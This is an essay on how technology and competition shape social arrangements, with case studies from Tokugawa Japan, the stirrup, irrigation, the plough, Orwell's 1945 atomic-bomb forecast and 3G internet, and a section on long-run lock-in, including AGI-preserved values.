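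Kerala's traders also had an easier problem than people who have to restrain one another. Both sides of a sale gain from it, and a buyer can see whether the fish has arrived. An agreement to leave enough fish for next year would require each crew to know how much the others had caught. Jensen notes that catches are hard to monitor, especially when boats sell in different markets, as they commonly did once they had phones.

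## Which of the viable arrangements prevails, and how long it lasts

A technology usually leaves more than one arrangement viable. Two neighbours with fast boats can both keep raiding each other or can take turns raiding, and a country rich in oil can have a government like Norway's or like Saudi Arabia's. Which arrangement prevails depends partly on competition, because some arrangements help societies outgrow or conquer others, or lead others to copy them. It also depends on where people start, because an arrangement that would suit everyone may never spread if the first to try it end up worse off.

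### How competition closes off choices

The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls his theory of the part competition plays "military–economic adaptationism". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, he presented it as a reply to the view that technology only gives people new options. He argues that military and economic competition pushes people to take those options.

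When a technology appears, each group can use it, ignore it or ban it. Then one group finds a use that brings it more wealth, people or military strength, which it uses to expand. The groups around it lose trade, land or safety. They can adopt the same practice, copy the parts that suit them, or carry on as before and keep losing. The practice can spread in this way even if nobody likes the result.

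Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that farming probably spread this way, although early farmers had poorer nutrition and more disease than hunter-gatherers. If a valley can feed 50 foragers or 500 farmers, the farmers can take it even if each fights only half as well as a forager, because together they have the strength of 250 foragers. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Most of them would probably not have chosen a world of farmers, but no one could choose for the whole world.

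Selection through growth alone can be very slow. Suppose the societies with some arrangement hold a tenth of the world's resources, and their resources grow 1 percent a year faster than everyone else's. They start with one-ninth as much as the rest, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.01 each year. They hold half of all resources once 1.01ᵗ = 9, which takes

*t* = ln 9 / ln 1.01 ≈ 221 years.

| Yearly growth advantage | Time from a hundredth of resources to half | Time from a tenth to half |
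|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 4,600 years | About 2,200 years |
| 1% | 462 years | 221 years |
| 5% | 94 years | 45 years |

An arrangement with a small advantage under one technology may not have time to spread before another technology changes what is advantageous. Farming stayed the main source of food and wealth for thousands of years, so even slight advantages had time to spread, but only 169 years separated James Watt's first commercial steam engines, in 1776, from the atomic bomb. Assadi thinks this rapid change is one reason why choice and imitation seem to matter more than selection in the modern world. Conquest and imitation can spread an arrangement much faster than growth can, since a government that has just lost a war may copy the winner's army within a few years.

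Dafoe thinks of these pressures as layers. Someone who invents a new kind of art can make it at home however they like. Spreading it everywhere takes money, so economic competition begins to matter, and a society that supports the art has to survive its neighbours' armies. In his thesis, Dafoe put the natural environment above both economic and military competition, because a society can beat all its rivals and still exhaust its soil.

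### Why historians who look closely disagree

People have used the term "technological determinism" for several claims besides this one. Some concern what Dafoe calls technological politics, in which builders design their aims into things. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. The historian Thomas Hughes used "technological momentum" to describe how a large system becomes hard to change once built. Langdon Winner worried that unintended consequences would carry societies in directions nobody had planned. Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul went further and wrote about technology almost as if it had a will of its own. Dafoe's theory doesn't need that idea, because in it the pressure on people comes from other people.

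Social constructivists, who study how people developed particular technologies, object that when they examine the decisions, they find only people with interests and ideas. Early bicycle makers disagreed about what a bicycle should be, and nobody could have known which design would win. Constructivists also object on moral grounds that calling a technology inevitable excuses the people who build it and discourages everyone else from imagining alternatives.

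Dafoe replies that the answer depends on the scale of the study. Scholars who examine single decisions tend to find people making choices, while those who compare centuries tend to find trends that nobody controlled. He imagines scientists who have explained ripples by wind and thrown stones and dismiss a colleague who notices that the sea is highest when the moon is overhead. The colleague is right about the pattern but can't explain it. Similarly, few decisions in a town's archives concern an invasion, yet nearly every society has eventually faced one.

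The analogy with tides shows that a pattern can be real even if people who study events closely miss it. But it gives little reason to believe in any particular historical pattern, because the world has industrialised only once, so nobody can check a pattern in industrialisation against thousands of cases as they can with tides.

Dafoe's theory is also hard to test because people anticipate competition. A government may reform its army long before anyone invades, and a reform made out of fear of invasion can look the same as one made out of admiration for a richer country. Dafoe acknowledges the problem. If every voluntary reform counts as anticipation of a threat, no evidence could count against the theory.

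His answer to the moral objection is more convincing. People who want to change events need to know where competition will undo their work, as it might if only one AI company stopped retraining its models.

### Tokugawa Japan and the American steamships

To test the theory, Dafoe looked for a society that had turned away from a useful military technology for reasons of its own. He chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the country's military rulers from 1603 to 1868. The warlords of the 16th century had fought with large numbers of guns. The shoguns ended the wars, restricted foreign contact and kept the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, at the top of society. In Dafoe's telling, they also "uninvented" firearms by gathering the gunsmiths in one place and paying them not to make guns until the country had lost the skill.

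That last part is probably a myth. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) traces its popularity to a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. Japanese historians have widely rejected the book. In 1687 peasants in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had only 200. In one group of mountain villages with 955 households, the number of hunting guns rose from 436 in 1745 to 586 in 1836. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell 2009) describes villagers who treated guns mainly as farm tools, for scaring or killing animals that damaged their crops. From the 1840s, as people grew anxious about disorder, they came to see guns as weapons again.

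The corrected history still fits Dafoe's theory. The shoguns did restrict gunmaking, but Japan kept its guns and lost most of its reasons to improve them. No lord had to keep up with a neighbour's new artillery, and for two centuries no foreign power seriously threatened the country. European states kept fighting one another and developed rifles and steam-powered warships.

In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with some of those steamships and demanded that Japan open its ports. He came back the next year with a larger fleet, and the shogunate signed a treaty. The shogunate's opponents overthrew it in 1868, in the Meiji Restoration. The new government copied Western industry and armies. Many of its leaders were samurai, but it abolished the privileges of their class, including, in 1876, the right to wear swords. By 1904 Japan was strong enough to go to war with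 Russia.

Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan could ignore foreign weapons for so long only because it was an island. On the Asian steppe, its rulers would have felt the threat of invasion much sooner. Suppose an attacker needs eight times the defender's strength to invade by sea, the two start out equal, and the attacker's strength grows 1 percent a year faster. The defence then holds for ln 8 / ln 1.01, or about 209 years. If the attacker needed sixteen times the defender's strength, the defence would last only about 70 years longer. Isolation suspends the pressure to adapt, but the society has more catching up to do when the isolation ends. Steam power also weakened Japan's sea barrier, because ships no longer had to wait for the wind.

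Military pressure didn't ensure that a society would adapt. Britain defeated China in the first Opium War a decade before Perry reached Japan, but China's rulers were slower to attempt reforms on the Japanese scale, and in 1895 they lost a war to Japan. This is consistent with Dafoe's theory that societies adapt or lose ground, but the theory doesn't predict which they will do. The pressure on Japan also didn't determine what replaced the shogunate. Japan's leaders could choose among several successful foreign models, and they based much of their 1889 constitution on Prussia's.

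### Do energy sources select values?

The historian Ian Morris applies the same kind of reasoning to morality in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022) summarises his claim as follows. Culture drifts towards whatever form of organisation lets a society capture the most energy, and people then come to regard that form as virtuous. Foragers had to keep moving to find food, and most of their societies were very egalitarian. Farming societies needed roads, ports and irrigation, and those that organised this work through a hierarchy won out. With fossil fuels, societies that gave more people freedom and a vote got richer.

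Morris describes Britain's change as the result of many decisions by people who didn't know where they would lead. As Atlantic trade and then industry made more people rich, some Britons argued that giving them a say in government would help the country use its new wealth. By the end of the 19th century, people who defended slavery had begun to look like crackpots. Morris says that energy shapes the advantages and disadvantages of people's choices but doesn't determine what kind of society they have. He adds that the correlations between energy and kinds of society are stronger than the evidence about causes.

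In a reply printed in Morris's book, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished between the values people hold and the values they ought to hold. Her distinction limits what we can conclude about ethics from Morris's history, since a belief can help a society burn more coal and still be wrong. The history also has exceptions. Ancient Athens was a farming society whose male citizens governed themselves by vote, although it also held many slaves. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union (Heilbroner's example against Marx) ran on fossil fuels but rejected liberal democracy. Morris could answer that neither regime lasted, but a handful of large industrial states is too small a sample to show that liberal values won because of the fuel.

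*Garbage In, Garbage Out* (Andrade, 2016) uses recent work in Chinese military history to examine Morris's earlier model, which scores East and West on an index of "social development". It criticises how Morris measured societies rather than his claim about values. But anyone who wants to show that selection favoured one kind of society also has to measure which societies were ahead, and by how much.

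### When nobody gains by going first

Suppose the merchants of a region choose between their old local measures and a new common one. The new measure pays a merchant 5 if his trading partner also uses it and 0 if not. The old measures pay 3 either way. If a share *p* of his partners have adopted the new measure, he can expect 5*p* from adopting it himself, so he gains by switching only if

5*p* > 3, or *p* > 0.6.

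Merchants do better with the new measures when more than 60 percent of them have switched, and with the old measures when fewer have. So if everyone starts with the old measures, they will all keep getting 3, though they would each get 5 if they all switched.

Now suppose someone invents a scale that shows both measures, so that a merchant who adopts the new one alone gets 2 instead of 0. Adoption then pays if 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 3, and the threshold falls to a third. If 40 percent of merchants already use the new measure, the scale makes its use grow instead of decline, even though the payoff once everyone has adopted it is still 5. If a lone adopter got more than 3, adoption would pay however few others had adopted.

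An outside threat can also lower the threshold by making the old arrangement worse. If the old measures were worth only 1 to a merchant and the lone adopter still got 0, the new measure would spread once a fifth of merchants used it. Perry's ships may have had this effect in Japan, where a lord who wanted to modernise had less to lose once the old order could no longer protect him.

A new arrangement can start small because merchants trade more with some people than with others. Suppose a port has a tenth of the region's merchants, who do 70 percent of their business with one another. If they all adopt the new measure, each can expect at least 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so the port can keep the new measure even if nobody elsewhere adopts it. If the extra income makes the port grow faster than other towns, its share of trade may eventually become large enough for the new measure to pass the threshold.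 Competition can therefore spread an arrangement that no merchant would have tried alone.

Thresholds are one source of path dependence, in which earlier events decide between outcomes that were all viable. Two regions with identical merchants and payoffs will end up with different measures if 55 percent of merchants have adopted the new one in the first region and 65 percent in the second. A small accident, such as a prince's enthusiasm or a warehouse fire that destroyed many scales, could have reversed either result, but it would hardly have mattered if adoption had been at 5 or 95 percent.

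Money already spent also helps an existing arrangement last, which is part of what Hughes called technological momentum. Suppose an old electricity system costs a town 5 a year, including 2 to repay the loan that built it, and a new system would cost 4 a year in total. A town with no electricity would choose the new system, but a town with the old one must repay the loan either way, so switching would save it only 3 a year and cost it 4. It will keep the old system until the plant wears out or becomes more expensive to run. The momentum can outlast any single power station, because generators, cables and appliances wear out at different times and each replacement has to work with the rest.

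Britain kept many small local electricity suppliers long after larger networks had become cheaper, for as long as it was willing to pay the extra cost. Hughes argued that the small suppliers suited the country's attachment to local government. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe says that the system lasted until the Second World War, when its costs became excessive and Britain adopted a national grid. But Parliament voted for the grid in 1926 and it was working by the mid-1930s, so if a war made the costs excessive, it was more likely the First World War.

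Dafoe thinks that many claims of path dependence are exaggerated. For example, he suspects that petrol cars would have beaten electric cars in the early 20th century even if investors had backed electric cars, given the costs and benefits of the two technologies at the time. Wiblin suggests that early investment might still have brought practical electric cars forward by five or ten years. By contrast, the essay *No True Scotland* collects cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technological paths, and concludes that there are more viable paths than we would naively assume.

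Both views can be right, because the threshold depends on how much better one option is. If the new measure paid 20 when both partners used it and 2 to a lone adopter, it would spread once about 6 percent of merchants had adopted it, and accidents would rarely stop it. We expect history to matter most where the options are nearly equal or a lone adopter loses a lot. Many political arrangements are probably like this, since a single soldier who stops obeying orders gains much less than an army that stops together.

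### Competition or deliberate choice

Assadi asks whether competition will go on shaping the future as it did with farming. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. In his account, three things could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that are profitable or militarily useful but unwanted. States could coordinate closely enough to ban them by agreement. Or defence could become so strong that each community could ignore what the others did.

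If an evolutionary future is inevitable without a world government, strong coordination or strong defence, its probability is at least the probability that all three fail to appear. Suppose someone gives a world government an even chance, strong coordination an even chance if there is no world government, and strong defence an even chance if there is neither. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least one in eight. If the three chances stay equal, each would have to rise to about 79 percent to bring this minimum below 1 percent.

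Assadi concedes that people today often make choices that seem to put them at a competitive disadvantage. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although fossil fuels generally do more harm, and some constitutions and religions have kept their features for centuries. He gives two reasons why the freedom to make such choices may be temporary. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, growth must eventually stop, and the population might then increase until most people had little to spare for anything except survival. Technological change may also slow down, which would give selection more time to eliminate uncompetitive choices than it has had since the industrial revolution.

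The argument's weakest premise is that competition must win if none of the three conditions holds. An unwanted practice that brought its users an extra 0.1 percent of growth a year would need about 2,200 years to go from a tenth of the world's resources to half. In that time, people could restrict it by much weaker means than a world government. In 1987, for example, states agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and to restrict trade with countries that stayed outside the treaty. The best reply is that a long future contains many such periods, and people would have to keep up the restrictions through all of them.

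### When an arrangement could last indefinitely

How long an arrangement lasts depends on the risk that something will end it, and on whether that risk falls over time. With a constant 1 percent risk each year, an arrangement has an even chance of lasting 69 years but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. Any constant risk will almost certainly end it eventually. If the yearly risk is 1 percent for the first century and halves at the start of each century after that, the arrangement has about a 13 percent chance of lasting forever. Lock-in occurs when an arrangement lasts for a very long time because nothing able to change it remains.

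The philosopher William MacAskill thinks events this century could have effects of this kind. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. If the future had even odds of turning out either excellent or worthless, a fall of that size would move the odds to about 79 to 21, in one direction or the other, by 2100. MacAskill expects most of the change to come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

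Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that those causes might include a global concentration of power, AI-enforced institutions, people who don't die of old age, the design of new kinds of beings, and the settlement of space. Settlement could have lasting effects if a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, because whoever arrives first could then keep it. Strong defence protects a community's freedom to choose in Assadi's argument, but in MacAskill's it could preserve the choices of whichever group settles first, including bad ones.

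An arrangement could become permanent even if it doesn't start that way. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenched power gives rulers the means to secure a longer one. A world government that was safe for only ten years might use that time to develop better surveillance or weaken its remaining opponents, and so become safe for the next thirty. This is one way the yearly risk of an arrangement ending can fall over time.

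Many rulers have intended their order to last forever and none has yet succeeded, which is good reason to doubt all this. MacAskill replies that the new mechanisms would remove some causes of past failures, though he says he isn't very confident that these mechanisms will appear. Even if this century does settle a great deal, people also may not know how to influence the outcome for the better. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-run future, MacAskill (2025) calls uncertainty about whether such work can succeed the strongest argument against his approach.

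Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do almost all human work at least as well as people. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of someone's values without any loss, and to build institutions that would go on pursuing those values far into the future. They claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it or should.

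Past regimes have ended through foreign intervention, the ageing and death of their rulers, or social change among the people they ruled. AI systems need not age, and their owners can copy them. Stored information can also survive almost any number of small errors. Suppose an archive keeps three copies of every digit, and each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming corrupted in a given year. If the archive checks the copies every year and restores the majority value, a digit goes wrong only when at least two copies fail in the same year, which has a chance of about three in a million. With five copies, the chance is about one in a hundred million. If an AI system's goals drifted, its operators could similarly compare it with an earlier version and restore the earlier one.

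But a perfect record of someone's values may not preserve them, because someone still has to apply them to circumstances their author never imagined. The clause in the American constitution that lets Congress regulate commerce between the states has kept the same wording since 1789, but the courts have read it very differently over time. An AI system with a separate, explicit list of goals might avoid some of this. If its values were spread across many habits and rules of thumb, as human values seem to be, new experiences could change them in ways that were hard to notice. An earlier version of the system could check for such changes, but it would know less about the new circumstances than the version it was checking.

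Outsiders can also overthrow an arrangement. The Tokugawa order kept its own lords under control for two and a half centuries, but it fell within fifteen years of Perry's arrival. To last for ever, an institution would therefore have to govern everyone who might overthrow it or have a defence that none of them could ever overcome.

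## Checking the claim against history and past forecasts

Tokugawa Japan fits Dafoe's theory fairly well, but anyone who searches history long enough can find a case that fits almost any theory about technology. Testing the claim that technology X supports arrangement Y also requires looking for cases that might not fit. Suppose a historian sorts 100 societies like this.

| | Has Y | Lacks Y |
|---|---|---|
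| **Has X** | 30 | 10 |
| **Lacks X** | 45 | 15 |

Three-quarters of the societies with X have Y, and so do three-quarters of those without X, so X makes no visible difference, even though the historian could fill a book with accurate accounts of the 30 societies that have both. The 10 societies with X but not Y refute the claim that X requires Y, provided that they have lasted. The 45 with Y but not X refute the claim that Y is impossible without X. Testing the weaker claim that X makes Y more likely requires comparing the two rates.

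If only 20 of the 60 societies without X had Y, the rates of Y would be 75 percent with X and 33 percent without it. That large difference could still have arisen because societies with Y sought out X. The best evidence comes from places that got X for reasons unrelated to Y, such as their climate or, in Jensen's study of Kerala, a phone company's building schedule. Checking the proposed mechanism also helps. If X supports Y by making soldiers expensive, soldiers should have become expensive after X arrived and before Y did.

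### How a test can go wrong

The supposed effect of a technology may be its cause (reverse causation), because societies choose their technologies, as Heilbroner pointed out. Between the world wars, the United States and Britain developed long-range bombers while the main continental powers concentrated on fighters. Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, attributes the difference to geography. The United States and Britain needed to project power across water, and the continental powers expected to fight for the air above nearby battlefields. Without this explanation, someone might conclude that bombers make a country prefer distant wars to large armies. Lynn White described technology as an open door. Roland adds that someone has to open it, and that in modern states this is often an engineer working for the people who want to go through.

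Another error is to choose cases because they fit the claim. This is especially common in military history, because historians remember the weapons that won famous battles. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing, particularly when writing about "revolutions in military affairs".

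The fact that an arrangement exists does not show that it is stable. Chariots dominated warfare in the Near East from the 18th century BC. In about 1275 BC, the Egyptians and Hittites brought an estimated 5,000 of them to an indecisive battle at Kadesh. An observer there could have pointed to five centuries of evidence that states had to keep chariots and the aristocrats who drove them. Within another hundred years, chariots had lost their dominance. Iron weapons may have let infantry stand up to them, but Roland lists other possible explanations, including new infantry tactics and the ruinous cost of the arms race. The chariot's decline is therefore weaker evidence for the political effects of iron than it looks.

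### The stirrup and feudalism

White's claim about the stirrup in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) revised an older theory. The German historian Heinrich Brunner had argued that Charles Martel, the ruler of the Franks, created a heavy cavalry at about the time he defeated a Muslim army at Poitiers in 732. To pay for it, Martel took land from the church and gave it to men who would fight for him on horseback. White showed that Martel had begun taking the land before the battle, so the battle could not have been his reason for starting.

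White thought that the stirrup had given rise to a landed warrior aristocracy in western Europe. He traced its spread through archaeological finds and dated its arrival there to Martel's time. Stirrups held a rider in place, so he could charge with a lance under his arm and strike with the weight of the horse. This made armoured horsemen very effective, but horses, armour and years of training were expensive. Rulers therefore gave warriors land in return for service, and the warriors became a landed aristocracy. According to the summary by MIT OpenCourseWare (2016), White settled on the stirrup as the only logical solution left. That reasoning is weak if he overlooked a plausible alternative, and he may have done so.

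The historians Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked the book in a 1963 review titled *Technical Determinism*. They mainly complained that White had drawn a long chain of conclusions from very little evidence. Later work has supported them. Archaeologists have found stirrups in few 8th-century graves of Frankish warriors. The military historian Bernard Bachrach argued that Martel's wars depended mainly on infantry and sieges. The charge with a lance held under the arm seems to have become standard only around 1100, and the Bayeux Tapestry shows some Norman horsemen of 1066 still throwing their spears or stabbing overarm. If Martel's horsemen did not fight in the new way, the stirrup can't explain why he gave them land.

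The stirrup has both kinds of exception. The Chinese had stirrups by the 4th century and the Byzantines by about 600, but neither developed western feudalism. Soldiers in Hammurabi's Babylon held land in return for service some 2,500 years before Martel, and the Parthians fought with armoured lancers who had no stirrups. In a discussion of White's book, Sloan says that White had to explain why the stirrup was associated so uniquely with Martel's dynasty. He credits White with rejecting a popular story that stirrups helped Gothic cavalry beat the Romans at Adrianople in 378, since the Goths had none. But he thinks White still assumed that cavalry replaced infantry for technical reasons.

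White's defence against the exceptions was that the stirrup was a "catalyst", which produced feudalism only in a society that already had the right ingredients. Roland defends him against the charge of determinism on the same grounds. But a claim about a catalyst can be tested only if someone lists the other ingredients in advance. If White takes the list from the Franks, no other society can count against him, because every other society will differ from the Franks in some way. The defence also doesn't answer the evidence about graves and lances, which concerns the Franks themselves, the one society where the catalyst was supposed to have worked.

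### Irrigation and despotism

In *Oriental Despotism* (1957), Karl Wittfogel argued that large irrigation works need thousands of labourers and central direction, and that whoever directs the labourers can rule everybody else. According to ISET's *Link Between Irrigation and Autocracy* (2015), Adam Smith and Karl Marx had already noticed that irrigation and autocracy went together. Egypt, Mesopotamia and China seem to support the claim, but they can't independently test it because they are the cases that suggested it.

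Bali is the best-known counterexample. Many villages there share the tunnels and canals that carry stream water to their rice terraces. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing found that farmers' associations met at a network of water temples and decided when each group would flood its fields and plant, without orders from a royal irrigation department.

An invented example, similar to Lansing's own models, shows how this could last. A farmer upstream and a farmer downstream can each harvest 10 units of rice. If they plant at the same time, both need water at once, and the downstream farmer loses 3. If they plant at different times, rats and insects move from one field to the other, and each farmer loses 5. Planting together therefore gives them 10 and 7, while planting apart gives them 5 each. Neither gains by changing his date alone, so planting together is an equilibrium. Any shared date works,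 so they need someone to announce one but don't need anyone to enforce it. The upstream farmer would even give up some water to keep his neighbour on the same schedule. If each farmer lost only 2 to pests, the downstream farmer would get 8 by planting at another time, and the arrangement would fail.

In the 1970s, officials encouraged Balinese farmers to plant new rice varieties as often as they could. Pests multiplied, and many farmers went back to the temples' schedules. This supports Lansing's account of what the temples were for. But Bali also had kings, and some anthropologists believe they played a larger part in irrigation than Lansing thought. Bali is therefore clearer evidence against Wittfogel's mechanism, that shared waterworks need a central director, than against a general link between irrigation and autocracy.

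Testing that link requires a larger sample. In *Irrigation and Autocracy*, Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017) found that countries whose agriculture depended on irrigation are about six points less democratic than countries with rain-fed farming, on a scale from −10 to 10. They found a similar pattern across regions within countries.

Strong rulers might have built the canals, just as they might have made their subjects grow grain. Bentzen and colleagues dealt with this much as Mayshar and colleagues did, by measuring how much irrigation *could* raise yields, given the geography, instead of how much irrigation people had built. This rules out reverse causation, but a dry climate might still affect politics in other ways, for example by favouring herders over farmers or making a region easier to invade. Wingender told ScienceNordic that North African countries are markedly less democratic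 than European ones "largely due to" their historical agriculture. That claim is stronger than the average supports, since the regions also differ in their colonial history and oil.

Bentzen and colleagues also propose a different mechanism from Wittfogel's. They argue that in dry areas, nearly all the wealth lies in the few watered fields and the water for them. Irrigation let landed elites monopolise both, and these elites were later strong enough to resist democracy. *Irrigation and Autocracy* reports that landholding is more unequal where people depend more on irrigation, both in modern countries and in premodern societies described by ethnographers. Wittfogel would expect a strong state and weak private landowners, so this evidence counts against his explanation even though the study supports his conclusion. The explanation matters for prediction because farmers could escape despotism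 by managing the canals themselves if Wittfogel were right, but would also need to own the land if the landowner theory is correct.

Exceptions remain in both directions. India irrigates much of its farmland and has held competitive elections for most of its history since independence, while autocratic tsars ruled Russia, where farms relied on rain. These exceptions are compatible with an average difference of six points, but they count against the claim that irrigation "produces" autocracy.

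### The plough and women's work

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup argued that ploughing had shaped ideas about the proper place of women. Men and women who farm with hoes and digging sticks can share the work fairly evenly. Ploughing takes upper-body strength, to pull the plough or control the animal pulling it. It also reduces the need for weeding, which women usually did, and is much harder than hoeing to interrupt while minding small children. Where people used ploughs, men therefore did most of the work in the fields and women worked at home, and people came to see this as natural.

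In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) first checked whether women did less of the farm work in societies with ploughs. The Ethnographic Atlas has information on ploughs for 1,156 societies, of which 159 had them. It grades farm work from 1 (men only) to 5 (women only), with an average of 3. Societies with ploughs scored 0.88 lower than otherwise similar societies without them. A smaller, more detailed sample showed that women in plough societies did less of every farming task, especially preparing the soil, planting and tending crops. Outside farming, the division of labour hardly differed, except that women in plough societies carried fewer loads. Boserup's argument predicts this pattern.

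They then matched 7,612 present-day language groups to societies in the Atlas and estimated the share of each country's people whose ancestors used the plough. The table compares a country where nobody's ancestors used the plough with one where everybody's did, after allowing for income, climate and several features of the ancestral societies.

| Outcome, around 2000–2010 | Average country | Estimated difference with plough ancestry |
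|---|---|---|
| Women aged 15–64 in the labour force | 51% | 12.4 points lower |
| Firms with a woman among the main owners | 35% | 15.2 points lower |
| Seats in parliament held by women | 12% | 4.8 points lower |

The result for parliaments depends on adjusting for income. Plough countries tend to be richer, and richer countries elect more women, so without the adjustment the difference is about half as large and could be due to chance.

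Alesina and colleagues acknowledge that societies with unequal ideas might have been more willing to adopt the plough. When they added controls for private property, war, communism, oil and religion, the estimate for women's work stayed between 9 and 15 points. Because controls can't cover every difference between societies, they also used climate and soil. Wheat, barley and rye need large areas prepared quickly, which makes a plough valuable. Sorghum and millet benefit much less from one, though they feed about as many people and are cooked in similar ways. Land suited to wheat, barley and rye predicted both ploughs and less equal attitudes, and estimates based on this difference between crops agreed with the simpler ones. The suitability figures come from the same FAO database whose errors have caused problems in other studies.

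The evidence is weaker in comparisons within countries. In surveys that recorded only where people lived, attitudes were still less equal in districts with more plough ancestry, but the difference in women's employment disappeared. Censuses from eight countries recorded the ethnic group of each of 4.5 million women, and those from plough-using groups were 4 percentage points less likely to work. The difference was clear in six of the eight countries but absent in Mongolia, where people lived mainly by herding even if they owned ploughs. There was no clear difference in the Philippines either, and Alesina and colleagues can't explain why.

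Few of the women in these figures have ever used a plough, so the technology's effect seems to have outlasted its use. Beliefs might have preserved it, but so might laws about property and voting, or industries that came to rely on men. To isolate the role of beliefs, Alesina and colleagues studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who grew up under the same laws as their neighbours. Those whose ancestors used ploughs held less equal views about gender roles, and the women among them were less likely to work. At least part of the effect therefore passed from parents to children. Someone who looked only at present technology could not correctly explain these attitudes.

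An effect can persist and still be small compared with other influences. Adding ancestral plough use to the calculation explains about 6 percentage points more of the variation in women's employment between countries. In the United States, the share of women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25 percent to 46 percent between 1950 and 1970, a bigger change in twenty years than the whole estimated effect of the plough. The direction of the effect can even reverse. In the north-eastern United States, women were available for the first factories because they produced relatively little in farming. Nearly all of Europe ploughed, so the theory cannot explain why Western European countries differ from one another.

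### Orwell's forecast of 1945

These studies were written after the outcome was known. A forecast is a harder test because its author can't choose cases that fit. George Orwell made one in *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima. He complained that hardly anyone was asking the most important question, how hard the bomb was to make.

In 1945, George Orwell started from a general rule that expensive weapons favour despotism, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance. In his view, muskets and rifles had made the American and French revolutions possible and had let small nations fight for independence. Tanks, battleships and bombers had reversed this, and the number of states able to fight a major war had fallen from five in 1939 to three. The atomic bomb seemed to need an industrial effort that only three or four countries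 could manage, so he expected it to leave two or three "super-states", none able to conquer the others. They would tacitly agree not to use the bomb on one another and would rule everyone else. He called this a permanent "cold war" and feared it could be as stable as the slave empires of antiquity.

| What Orwell expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Only three or four countries can make the bomb | Nine have it eighty years later, including North Korea, which is poor |
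| The Soviet Union will have it within a few years | It tested one in 1949 |
| The great powers won't use it on one another | They haven't |
| Two or three self-contained empires divide the world | Two blocs led by superpowers formed, but China broke with Moscow and many countries joined neither |
| Subject peoples lose all power to revolt | Nearly all the European colonies became independent within thirty years |
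| The system is extremely stable | The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a war between the superpowers |

Orwell predicted relations between the great powers very well. He inferred something close to nuclear deterrence from one structural feature, at a time when many people expected either world government or another world war. His worst mistake was about the rest of the world. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today. Some of the increase came from existing countries that joined late, such as Italy and Japan, but most came from the end of empires. France lost Algeria in 1962, two years after testing its first atomic bomb in the desert there.

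Orwell's reasoning failed when he moved from war between great powers to rebellion. He wrote of "the dominant weapon" as though every conflict in an age had the same one. The bomb determined whether the great powers could conquer each other, but it was almost useless for collecting taxes from a hostile village or finding guerrillas among its people. In those conflicts the important weapon was still the rifle, which kept getting cheaper, and the Soviet Union and China gave large numbers of them to rebels against their rivals.

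He also drew his rule about weapons from cases that fitted it. The American rebels carried muskets, but so did the tsar's conscripted serfs and the troops who conquered much of India. He admitted there would be exceptions but didn't say how many would refute the rule.

The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell’s 5 greatest essays* (2013) observes that Orwell, like everyone else in 1945, did not consider what would happen if a super-state collapsed. He thought only slow changes in population could upset the balance. A state that no enemy can conquer may still fail because its own officials and republics stop obeying, as the Soviet Union did despite having tens of thousands of warheads.

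### The internet and democracy

Orwell remarked that people had once expected the radio to bring nations together, but governments had used it to keep them apart. Fifty years later many people had similar hopes for the internet. In 2000 President Clinton compared China's attempts to control it to nailing jelly to a wall. After the Arab uprisings that began in 2010, some writers called it "liberation technology". They argued that citizens would learn what their governments wanted to hide and organise protests more easily, so autocrats would lose control.

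Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya tested the first part of this argument in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2019). 3G was the first generation of mobile networks on which people could browse freely and share videos. It reached different regions at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in regions with and without new coverage, as Jensen did in Kerala. Their surveys covered about 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017.

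In an average region, 39 percent of people gained access over the decade. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent. If the effect is proportional, going from no coverage to full coverage would lower confidence by about 6.4 points. The share of people who thought the government was corrupt rose by 1.4 points, from 77 percent.

Guriev and colleagues found no decline in confidence in government before 3G arrived, which suggests that phone companies had not simply built networks first in places already turning against the government. They also found that 3G lowered confidence when they estimated its effect using regional differences in lightning, which damages equipment and slows the spread of coverage where it is frequent. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change. Older 2G phones,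 which offered little more than calls and texts, did not reduce approval of the government.

The effect appeared only where the government did not censor the internet. Among those countries, it was stronger where the government controlled newspapers and television, which left the internet as the main independent source of news. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval. This suggests that people were learning how their governments really behaved, although Guriev and colleagues could not measure how much of the effect came from false stories. The optimists were right that independent news can hurt a bad government, but they underestimated how easily a government could block that news while still letting people have phones.

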